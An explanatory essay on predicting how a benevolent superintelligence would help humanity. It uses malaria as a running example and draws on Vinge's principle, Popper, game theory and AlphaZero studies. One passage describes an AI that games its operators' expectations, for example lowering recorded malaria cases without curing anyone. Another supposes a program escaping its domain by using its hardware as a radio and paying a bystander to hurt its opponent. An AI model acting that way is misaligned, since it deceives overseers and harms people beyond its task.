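# Predicting how a benevolent superintelligent AI would help humanity

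## The question and its parts

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, from proving theorems to running a ministry. It is benevolent if it aims at what is good for people. No such machine exists as of late 2026, but people have been asking what one would do for humanity since the middle of the twentieth century. Their answers range from predictions that it would end disease and toil to the claim that nobody can know. Much of this variation seems to come from people answering different questions. For example, someone can be quite sure that a benevolent superintelligence would reduce malaria deaths but have no idea how it would do so.

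### Origins

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its first well-known form. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) described a machine that could design a better machine, and expected an "explosion" after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". People usually cite his later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which describes a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with setting out the basic argument for an intelligence explosion.

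Good was already unsure how much of this he could foresee. He believed his theory of the brain would partly explain how the first such machine behaved. But other machines would design the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, met the same difficulty in his fiction. He once sent the magazine editor John Campbell a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, reproduces Vinge's account in its entry *Vinge's Law*. Vinge concluded that writers should keep supermen offstage, or write about them as children or in disguise.

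Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the writer's problem into a claim about history. He wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology felt "an opaque wall across the future" wherever greater-than-human intelligence came in. Good intentions would not make the era beyond that point easier to foresee, because it would be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be". But he thought ordinary forecasting could be used to estimate roughly when that era would begin. Extrapolating the trend in computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

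### The example of malaria

Malaria is a useful case because hardly anyone disputes the goal and people already know a lot about the disease. Female *Anopheles* mosquitoes spread the parasite that causes it when they bite people. *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), the World Health Organization's summary of its annual malaria report, estimates 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with about 95% of the deaths in WHO's African Region. The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026) reports that children under five made up roughly three quarters of the region's malaria deaths and that the worldwide toll rose from 598,000 in 2023.

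An AI that set out to end malaria could build on several existing lines of work, including vaccines and drugs. WHO recommended the first malaria vaccine in 2021, and by April 2026, 25 countries were rolling out malaria vaccines to protect 10 million children a year. The parasite keeps adapting to drugs. Artemisinin derivatives became the main treatment after older drugs failed, and WHO now counts at least eight African countries with confirmed or suspected drug resistance. One response is ganaplacide–lumefantrine, the first combination therapy without artemisinin.

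Better housing could also help, since screened windows and closed eaves keep mosquitoes away from sleeping people. The evidence for housing is less direct. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) lists rising living standards and urbanization as likely contributors to the fall in transmission since 2000, but these involve many changes besides better housing.

Gene drives are the most unusual option. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive causes nearly all of them to inherit it. This lets an altered gene spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the carriers. Engineers might use a gene drive to make mosquitoes infertile or unable to host the parasite. WHO lists genetic modification of mosquitoes among the technologies still in development.

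### What "benevolent" and "superintelligent" rule out

Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity matters for forecasting. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind running very fast, while a strongly superhuman one is a different and better kind of mind. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. He thought most speculation assumed the weak kind, which still seems a fair complaint. The claim that an AI would "do a century of malaria research in a year" describes a large number of fast human researchers. That may be a decent guess about a weakly superhuman machine, but a strongly superhuman one could also think of things that the century of research would have missed.

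A benevolent AI is easy to confuse with an obedient one. The two will often act alike, and a benevolent AI might well conclude that people do best when it mostly does as they ask. But the two act differently when a request is a mistake. Suppose a health minister asks for a hundred million bed nets treated with pyrethroids, a standard class of insecticide. An obedient AI delivers them. A benevolent AI might offer a different net, or try to talk the minister out of the plan, because mosquitoes in 48 countries have confirmed resistance to pyrethroids.

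The early texts blur the distinction between obedience and benevolence. In his 1965 paper, Good called for a machine "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which is a hope about obedience, but his 1959 lecture spoke of serving human beings, which could mean either. Vinge moves within a few lines from "a willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's capabilities to a universe full of "benevolent gods". His slave satisfies every safe wish, "whatever that means". Somebody has to judge which wishes are safe, and a slave that does so is no longer simply obedient.

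A machine could also merely seem kind. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes an AI that models human psychology well enough to guess which results its operators expect, and then arranges for them to see those results. Malaria cases, for example, can easily go unrecorded, because common rapid tests miss the parasites that lack a particular gene, and aid cuts have forced health services to cancel or postpone most of their planned malaria surveys. A machine that sought only approval could lower the recorded number of cases without curing anyone, and for the first few years outsiders might struggle to tell it from a benevolent one. Asking what a *benevolent* superintelligence would do assumes this problem away, which is legitimate in a thought experiment but doesn't solve the problem.

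### Forecasts, wishes, specifications and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what the AI would do, and events can prove it wrong. A wish is what somebody hopes the AI would do, and a specification describes what its builders are trying to make it do. A scenario describes one way things could go, with no claim that they will.

Vinge's essay contains all of these. The window from 2005 to 2030 is a forecast. He lists wishes when he asks what people would want if they could attain their "most extravagant hopes": that humans become their own successors, that those who stay unaltered get benign treatment, and that nobody has to die. Rules built into the machine's mind, modeled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, are a specification. He expected that rules strict enough for safety would make the machine less able, and that it would then lose out to unrestricted rivals. His description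 of startled researchers protesting that they were only tweaking some parameters is a scenario.

People who fight malaria also use both predictions and specifications. Peter Sands heads the Global Fund, a large financier of malaria programmes. In *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*, Sands (2025) forecast that the figures for 2025 "will most likely show even more cases and deaths", and the next WHO count will show whether he was right. WHO's target of 4.5 deaths per 100,000 people is closer to a specification than a prediction, since it states what programmes should achieve. The actual rate in 2024 was 13.8.

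A wish is easier to mistake for a forecast when it concerns a benevolent superintelligence, because the machine by definition aims at the good. Wanting malaria to end is grounds for forecasting that the machine would end it only if ending malaria is good, all things considered, and within reach. A specification supports a forecast only as far as it determines behaviour, and "serve human beings" is compatible with almost any plan against malaria. Scenarios have the opposite weakness, because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

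People who hope to shape how superintelligent AI turns out can't avoid forecasting altogether, because a builder choosing between two specifications needs some idea of what a machine would do under each. But they can reasonably put other work first, as the Singularity Institute, an early research organisation on AI risk, did. It wrote that it did not see its job as foretelling whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, since there would be no point in intervening if the outcome were already fixed, and that it wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

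### Four questions

The forecast divides into four questions: what a benevolent superintelligence could do, what it would choose to do, by what methods, and how fast. People can answer some of these far better than others, and a strong answer to one lends little support to a guess about another. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of a chess program. As people become more confident of the program's strength, they become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move.

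Human achievements set a minimum for what a superintelligent AI *could* do, but nobody has a comparable way to set a maximum. WHO has certified 47 countries and one territory as free of malaria. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports that cases in the Greater Mekong region of Southeast Asia fell by nearly 90% despite long-standing drug resistance. A superintelligence could presumably use any tactic that worked there. The minimum may be lower than these successes suggest, because the places where malaria persists are probably harder ones and because tactics cost money. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, while the funding target for 2025 was $9.3 billion.

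Some of what the AI would *choose* is easy to predict. It would want fewer children to die of malaria, because almost any sensible view of what is good for people implies that. Its priorities and methods are harder to predict. It would have to decide how much effort malaria deserves compared with other causes of death. It might have to choose between saving the most children this year, with nets and drugs, and using the same resources to eradicate the disease. A gene drive could cross borders, so somebody would have to decide whether one country's objections should stop its neighbours from releasing it. More knowledge about mosquitoes would help with all of these decisions but wouldn't settle them, because they depend on what counts as good, and the word "benevolent" leaves much of that open.

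Questions about *methods* get the weakest answers. People have thought of fighting malaria with vaccines, drugs, housing and gene drives. A superintelligence might pick one of these, combine several, or do something nobody has thought of. A person who could reliably name its best plan would already be about as good at planning against malaria as it is. Even so, much popular speculation about AI and medicine tries to name the method.

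*Speed* falls somewhere in between, and guesses about it differ enormously. Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the arrival of superhuman intelligence. The record of the first malaria vaccine suggests a slower pace. allAfrica's *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress* (2026) reports that the vaccine is only beginning to deliver measurable results five years into its roll-out. Part of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which method the AI would use. Health workers have to bring a vaccine to each new cohort of children, whereas a gene drive would spread by itself as mosquitoes breed.

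Other delays would affect almost any method, so people can estimate them without knowing which one a superintelligence would use. Someone has to test the method, approve it, pay for it and get it to the people who need it. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) lists shrinking donor funding and inadequate coverage among the reasons the continent is missing its malaria targets, along with climate change and biological resistance. A superintelligence might find ways around the shortage of money too, so this doesn't prove that it would be slow. But even if it designed a perfect vaccine on its first day, the doses would still have to reach children in Nigeria, where almost a third of Africa's malaria deaths occur, and people already know something about how long that takes.

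## Why a smarter agent's actions cannot be foreseen in detail

It is hard to name a superintelligence's best plan against malaria, and this is one case of what AI alignment researchers call Vinge's principle. According to Arbital, the principle is that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play. The argument for the principle is mostly sound, but it supports a much narrower claim than "nobody can know what a superintelligence would do".

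### The argument from chess

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The example involves a weaker player who has no computer to help.

1. If the player could always predict Deep Blue's move, whatever the position, the player could make that move too.
2. A player who made Deep Blue's move in every position would play as well as Deep Blue.
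3. The player doesn't play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So the player can't always predict Deep Blue's move.

If programmers write a program that plays a game better than people do, even they cannot predict its exact moves without help.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) extends the argument from chess to decisions in general. He argues by contradiction that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its final goals.

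1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions as the superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. Nobody can be both as smart as it and less smart, so the supposition is false.

The argument is weaker outside chess. Chess players can measure strength by who wins, so "plays as well as" has a clear meaning. The proof depends on "as smart as", which has no such clear meaning. Yampolskiy's own survey with Brcic, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), marks the proof as not rigorous and puts a question mark against its definition of "superhuman".

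### Testing the premises

In chess, anyone who knows the right move can make it, because pushing a piece takes no skill. Most actions do take skill, so a patient can correctly predict that a surgeon will take out his appendix without being able to do it himself. Yampolskiy's version partly avoids this problem by speaking of decisions, since the patient could at least *decide* on the same operation.

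A bigger problem is that predicting a choice may be easier than finding it. A student who has seen the answer sheet can predict every answer the teacher will accept without knowing the subject. Similarly, if a superintelligence published its plans and kept to them, anyone who read them could predict its actions without becoming any smarter. So the proof can't conclude that someone who makes the same decisions is as smart unless it covers only predictions that people work out for themselves. With that restriction, it seems fine. The restriction matters less today than it might later, because no superintelligence exists yet to announce its plans or reveal its habits.

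A reader on Arbital asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all of its calculations by hand. In principle they could, but the reader concedes that it would take far too long. This is why Arbital adds the words "without machine aid". Somebody with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict the first one quite well, but they could also use the copy to play as well as Deep Blue. People who want to know what a future AI would do don't have its program to run.

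The argument also applies only to a predictor who is right every time, and many choices are obvious to everyone. A beginner can predict that Deep Blue will deliver checkmate when it has the chance. A decent club player might foresee most of its moves and still lose every game, because a single move they miss can decide the result. Strictly, the chess argument shows only that the weaker player's prediction fails in at least one position.

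In a small enough domain, even that much doesn't follow. People can search noughts and crosses completely, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The premise that the machine plays better is simply false there. (The person might still fail to guess the machine's exact opening, since every first move leads to a draw if both sides play correctly. But the person could list all the sound moves in advance.)

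A forecaster can be useful without being certain. Yampolskiy grants that people may predict a superintelligence better than chance. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes follow predictable rules at a coarse scale even when no shortcut exists for predicting their details. Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise say that the proof doesn't rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and they ask how much predictability would be sufficient, a question the proof doesn't help answer.

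Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, argue for the same limit in a different way. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will conclude before it has weighed the reasons. If some fairly simple procedure could predict the system's decisions, the system could run that procedure on itself and learn its conclusion in advance, which contradicts the assumption. So no such procedure exists. They defend the assumption only as intuitive, without proving it, and they concede that the argument doesn't rule out predictions that are merely probable. For example, a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it.

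They also explain why it may be possible to determine whether a particular AI is safe, even though no general method can do this for every possible AI. A famous result in computer science shows that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue that no program can determine, for every possible AI, whether it is safe to run. But the same reasoning implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave like a calculator, and people still build reliable calculators.

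The arguments prove that if an agent makes better decisions than a person in some domain, the person, working unaided, will fail to predict at least some of those decisions. They don't prove that the person will fail to predict most of them, and they give no way to tell in advance which predictions will fail.

### Rich domains and the air conditioner

Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The domain must also matter, since a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses would surprise nobody. Surprises should be common in what writers on alignment call a rich domain, which has too many options to search or rules that people know too poorly to set firm limits on what is possible. Chess meets the first condition, while medicine and politics meet both.

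Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when a human mind can't hold all of its possible strategies. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but an AI that is less competent than people overall can also surprise them by searching a part of the domain where people have trouble looking. The article suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are cases of this. If so, they are weak evidence that the algorithms were smart.

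A stronger kind of uncontainability arises when the agent knows facts that people don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates this by imagining that someone sends the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. People then could have understood how running cold river water over a house's surfaces would cool it. An air conditioner instead compresses a gas, which makes it hot, lets that heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. Eleventh-century builders might have managed to build the machine from detailed enough drawings, but they would still have been astonished when cold air came out, because they didn't know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature.

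The builders are worse off than a weak chess player who sees Deep Blue's move. The player knows all the rules and can often work out afterwards why the move was good. The builders can't tell that the plan is good even when they can see all of it, because they don't know the physical rule that makes it work.

Yampolskiy collects Arbital's arguments for and against expecting a superintelligence to use methods that people could not foresee. Human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and the tricks people have found for exploiting it were often surprising, so more such tricks probably exist. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to have the true laws of the universe. On the other side, people have tested some rules so thoroughly that even a superintelligence presumably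 couldn't break them. It could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, for example. The absence of visible aliens is also weak evidence against certain powers, such as faster-than-light travel, since a civilisation that had them would have found it easier to get here.

The historical argument is good evidence that large surprises lie ahead. But it may exaggerate their size in well-tested areas, because medieval builders had no tested theory of gases, whereas modern chemists have a very good theory of chemical reactions. Arbital also warns against assuming too quickly that a domain is small. A program that plays noughts and crosses runs on a physical computer. If it could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, its domain would no longer be small.

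### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made a related argument that doesn't depend on one agent being smarter than another. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked thinkers such as Marx who claimed to have found laws that govern the course of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) follows Popper's own summary and lays out the argument in five steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history. So there can't be a theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and the central aim of these thinkers was misguided.

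The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Predicting a discovery in full requires stating it, and anyone who can state it and knows it is true has already made it. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food.

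Popper himself allowed that economists can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. He also admitted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge wasn't a logical proof, and he offered a separate, formal one. That proof covers only self-prediction. In a passage that Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, Popper wrote that no scientific predictor can predict "its own future results", which leaves open whether another predictor could. A superintelligence might therefore be able to predict what human scientists will find. People are badly placed to predict its discoveries, because they would need to make them first.

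One serious objection is that Popper's key step is true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares him to a professor who tells his class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because you can't know the right answer to a question you don't know the right answer to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, if "future knowledge" means things that people will know and currently don't, then nobody has it now, but the definition doesn't show that there will be any or that it will matter.

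The objection seems logically correct, but it only slightly weakens the argument here. The historical evidence that unforeseen discoveries matter is strong, and the column accepts that they will probably continue to matter. The argument is therefore a well-supported generalisation rather than a proof. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some of his critics but finds that his argument rests on a weak form of historicism. Anyone who uses the argument does have to trust that knowledge will keep growing and shaping events.

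Popper's argument also applies only to the content of a discovery. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. Someone with no idea how to solve a problem could likewise expect a superintelligence to solve it.

### Rational players who can't predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved that in some games perfectly rational players can't learn to predict one another. At first, this seems to further support Vinge's principle.

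In a simple game, two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they don't. When the prize is a dollar, the game has exactly one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone), in which each player chooses heads half the time. Neither can predict the other's next choice, but each can predict the other's probabilities, which counts as a good prediction.

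Foster and Young then replace the dollar with snacks. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes any of these things.

Suppose that the game so far leads A to expect tails from B. A then plays tails for certain. But if B is a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both of them can predict well only if at least one intends to choose at random, and a perfectly rational player does that only when both options look exactly equally good. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability *p*, this requires

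*p*·u(buy cone) + (1 − *p*)·u(eat chips) = *p*·u(drink coke) + (1 − *p*)·u(buy shake),

where u is the value that B places on each result. After a given number of rounds there are only finitely many ways that the game could have gone, so *p* can take only finitely many values. If B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero. In any given round, then, at least one player is almost certainly predicting badly.

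This simple version, which follows earlier work by James Jordan, assumes that the players ignore how a move today affects later rounds. Foster and Young's theorem drops that assumption and covers players who plan ahead, whatever they believe at the start and whatever rule they use to learn. Other assumptions remain:

- The game begins as one with two players and finitely many actions, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action some chance.
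- Small random amounts shift the payoffs once, before play starts. Both players know how these amounts are distributed, but each sees only their own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational, care less about later rounds than earlier ones, and learn only by watching what the other does.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts shrinks to zero over time, so a few bad forecasts don't count as failure. Foster and Young conclude that a positive fraction of the time, the probability a player predicts for some action differs substantially from the true one.

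The theorem has limited bearing on superintelligence. Its players are equally rational, so prediction fails because each reacts to the other, not because one is smarter. They are also opponents, whereas a benevolent AI would mostly want the people it helps to know what it was doing, and it could tell them. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that further restrictions on the game can make the players predictable again. Foster and Young themselves point out that an outside observer may still find regularities in the players' average behavior.

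The theorem does matter when the AI has opponents, or when it reads forecasts about itself and reacts to them. A superintelligence trying to outwit a criminal gang would have good reason to do something the gang didn't expect. That makes its actions harder for the gang to predict, but less so for an outside observer.

### How this differs from randomness and chaos

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the creative unpredictability of intelligence isn't like the noise from a random number generator. If someone replaced all of Deep Blue's chess moves with random legal ones, the program would be at least as hard to predict, but it would lose to beginners. Deep Blue's moves surprise its opponent because they are better than the ones the opponent had thought of.

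Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability with Bayesian surprise, which is the difference between what an observer believes before and after seeing something. This helps distinguish the unpredictability of a die from that of a strong chess player. An observer who knows that a die is fair learns nothing about the die from another roll, but a strong and unexpected chess move can change what the observer believes about the position, and perhaps about chess in general.

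A skilled agent is hard to predict for a different reason than a chaotic system such as the weather. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they ruin the forecast, and better measurements let forecasters see somewhat further ahead. Better measurements wouldn't help Deep Blue's opponent, who can already see exactly where every piece stands and still not know the next move. Skilled agents also tend to cancel small disturbances. If a gust of wind pushes a car sideways, the driver steers back, and the car arrives where it would have arrived anyway.

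Popper's case rests partly on the messiness of the world. According to McDonough, Popper contrasts clocks, which are orderly mechanisms, with clouds, which are not, and thinks the world is more cloudlike than modern scientists like to admit. Vinge's principle doesn't depend on the world being cloudlike. A chess program is about as clocklike as anything gets, yet weaker players can't predict its moves.

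### Malaria and biology that nobody knows yet

Malaria is a rich domain in both ways. The possible drugs and vaccines are too numerous to search, and biologists are far from fully understanding how the parasite, the mosquito and the human immune system interact. A superintelligence working on the disease might therefore use a method that depends on a fact nobody has discovered.

The history of malaria offers an example similar to the air conditioner. Until the late 1890s, nobody had shown that mosquitoes carry the disease, and many doctors blamed bad air from marshes. If a time traveller had given one of those doctors a modern bed net, the doctor would have understood how it kept insects off a sleeping child, but would have had no reason to think it would prevent fevers. Today's specialists could be in a similar position if they were given a compound that acts on an unknown weakness in the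 parasite. They might read the full design and see no reason to expect it to work. Unlike the doctor, though, they could run a trial to find out.

The method could still be a familiar one. If the main obstacles are money and staff, a superintelligence might spend most of its effort getting existing nets, drugs and vaccines to more people, and a forecaster who predicted that today would be right. But the AI would have compared those tools with options the forecaster can't list, so the forecaster has no good grounds for confidence.

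## What can be foreseen: results without methods

A weak chess player can be nearly certain that Deep Blue will win without knowing how. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses its title for this state of mind, in which confidence in the outcome grows as confidence in the exact actions falls. If that is right, Vinge's principle still allows people to make predictions about minds smarter than their own, as long as they predict results rather than exact actions.

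### Ratings and moves

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

When the players have equal ratings, d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 1/10, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it isn't quite a probability of winning. A score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The calculation uses only the two ratings and no moves, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can still use it.

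It is harder to measure how well people foresee the moves. Some evidence comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) gave four of the world's best players 52 positions to solve. The players chose AlphaZero's move in 13, or a quarter. The positions were unusually hard because they illustrated ideas AlphaZero learned late in its training. In an ordinary game the players would surely agree with the program much more often, since many moves are forced or obvious.

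But even a high rate of agreement doesn't make a whole game predictable. An observer who sees each position as it arises might guess the program's next move correctly 90% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting forty in a row right is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. At 60% accuracy, the chance is about one in 750 million. Yet if the observer knows that the program is rated 800 points above its opponent, they should expect it to average 0.99 points per game.

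Two versions of AlphaZero can choose different moves in the same position, even when they are close in strength. Schut and colleagues collected such positions by comparing two versions 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the Elo formula gives the stronger one an expected score of only 0.61.

### Why the result is not the sum of the moves

Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to argue that an observer can forecast the result of a game without adding up forecasts of the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the observer gives every legal move a probability. An observer with no idea what Deep Blue will play could give each of twenty legal moves 5%, and those figures would be well calibrated, because Deep Blue will play one of the twenty. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about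 each player's next move, but should still bet on Deep Blue to beat RandomBlue.

The observer should also respond differently to a surprising move from each player. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the move is probably better than it looks, so the observer should expect Deep Blue to do better than they had previously expected. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it was chosen at random, and the observer should expect RandomBlue to lose sooner.

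An observer with unlimited computing power could work out where every move leads, so its beliefs about the result would not be separate from its beliefs about the moves. Vingean uncertainty therefore affects only limited thinkers, who can know that a player chooses well without being able to check the choices.

### Surprises that people understood afterwards

The best-known surprising move by a machine came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Strong players usually avoided this so early in a game because it lets the opponent secure territory along the side. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human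 games, so it could estimate how likely a human was to play a given move. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, said that its estimate for move 37 was about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo played the move because its search rated it highly, and it won the game. Schut and colleagues call the move an exceptionally strong, novel idea.

Anyone who tried to predict AlphaGo's play by asking what a top professional would do would have given that move almost no chance. The result wasn't obvious to everyone either. Lee had expected to win the match easily, but he lost 4–1. Under Vingean uncertainty, people can be confident of the result only if they already know that the agent is stronger. People who ask about a superintelligence have already assumed that it is.

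Move 37 was a single move, and experts made sense of it in hindsight. Schut and colleagues tested more systematically whether people can learn from a machine's surprising choices. They began by looking inside AlphaZero for what they call concepts. When AlphaZero considers a position, its search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones, and its neural network represents each position in these lines as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a simple pattern in those numbers that was consistently stronger in the preferred line than in the rejected ones. In their notation, they sought the vector v with the smallest total weight such that

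v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the network's numbers in the preferred line and z⁻ for its numbers in a rejected one. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

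Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They first tried the puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines but no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
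|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then dropped it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pushed pawn weakens Black's king, so the detour has a purpose even though it looks pointless. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without that weakness.

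The study is small and had no comparison group that practised on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues concede that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. The grandmasters also saw only concepts that had passed the test of teachability, so their improvement is evidence only that people can understand some of a stronger player's surprising choices.

Other research is mixed on how far such understanding could go. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be detected in AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers,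 but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. If that pattern holds more widely, a stronger AI may be harder to understand, even in retrospect.

### What makes chess easy to call

Deep Blue's victory is easy to forecast because everyone knows its goal, it is able to win, and the rules don't change during the game. An AI that set out to help humanity would meet some of these conditions more fully than others.

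The goal of chess is checkmate, and people can agree on whether it has happened. The goal of a benevolent AI is much less definite, because the word "benevolent" doesn't specify its priorities.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* also objects to assuming that an intelligent system has a goal at all. It criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for defining intelligence, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the ability to predict and steer the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey without driving the car. This seems right as a point about definitions, and it limits what anyone can infer from capability alone. If a superintelligence only answered questions, its effect on malaria would depend on who used it and what they asked. The objection is weaker against an AI that is assumed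 to want to do good and to act on that.

A goal can be out of reach even for a far better player. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal reports beating Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, after starting with an extra queen. He traded off the other pieces as soon as he could, which left Stockfish with too little material to exploit its skill. Programmers have since trained engines specifically to play from such a deficit, and these do much better against people, so whether a goal is within reach also depends on the engine.

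A player doesn't have to be perfect for us to predict that it will win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes constructed positions that Stockfish scores as an advantage for one side but that are actually draws. Yet Stockfish easily beats any human from the normal starting position. Similarly, a superintelligence wouldn't need to understand all of biology to do better against malaria than people have.

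Ending malaria is probably achievable, since dozens of countries have already eliminated it. Nobody knows whether other hopes, such as abolishing death, are achievable. There is no equivalent of an Elo rating for the difficulty of such problems, because Elo ratings are calculated from many past chess games and no superintelligence has yet worked on any disease.

The rules of chess also guarantee that Deep Blue will win by moving pieces on the board. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a case from 2002 with no such guarantee. Bird and Layzell used a program that improves designs by trial and selection to try to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would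 never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts the researchers thought relevant.

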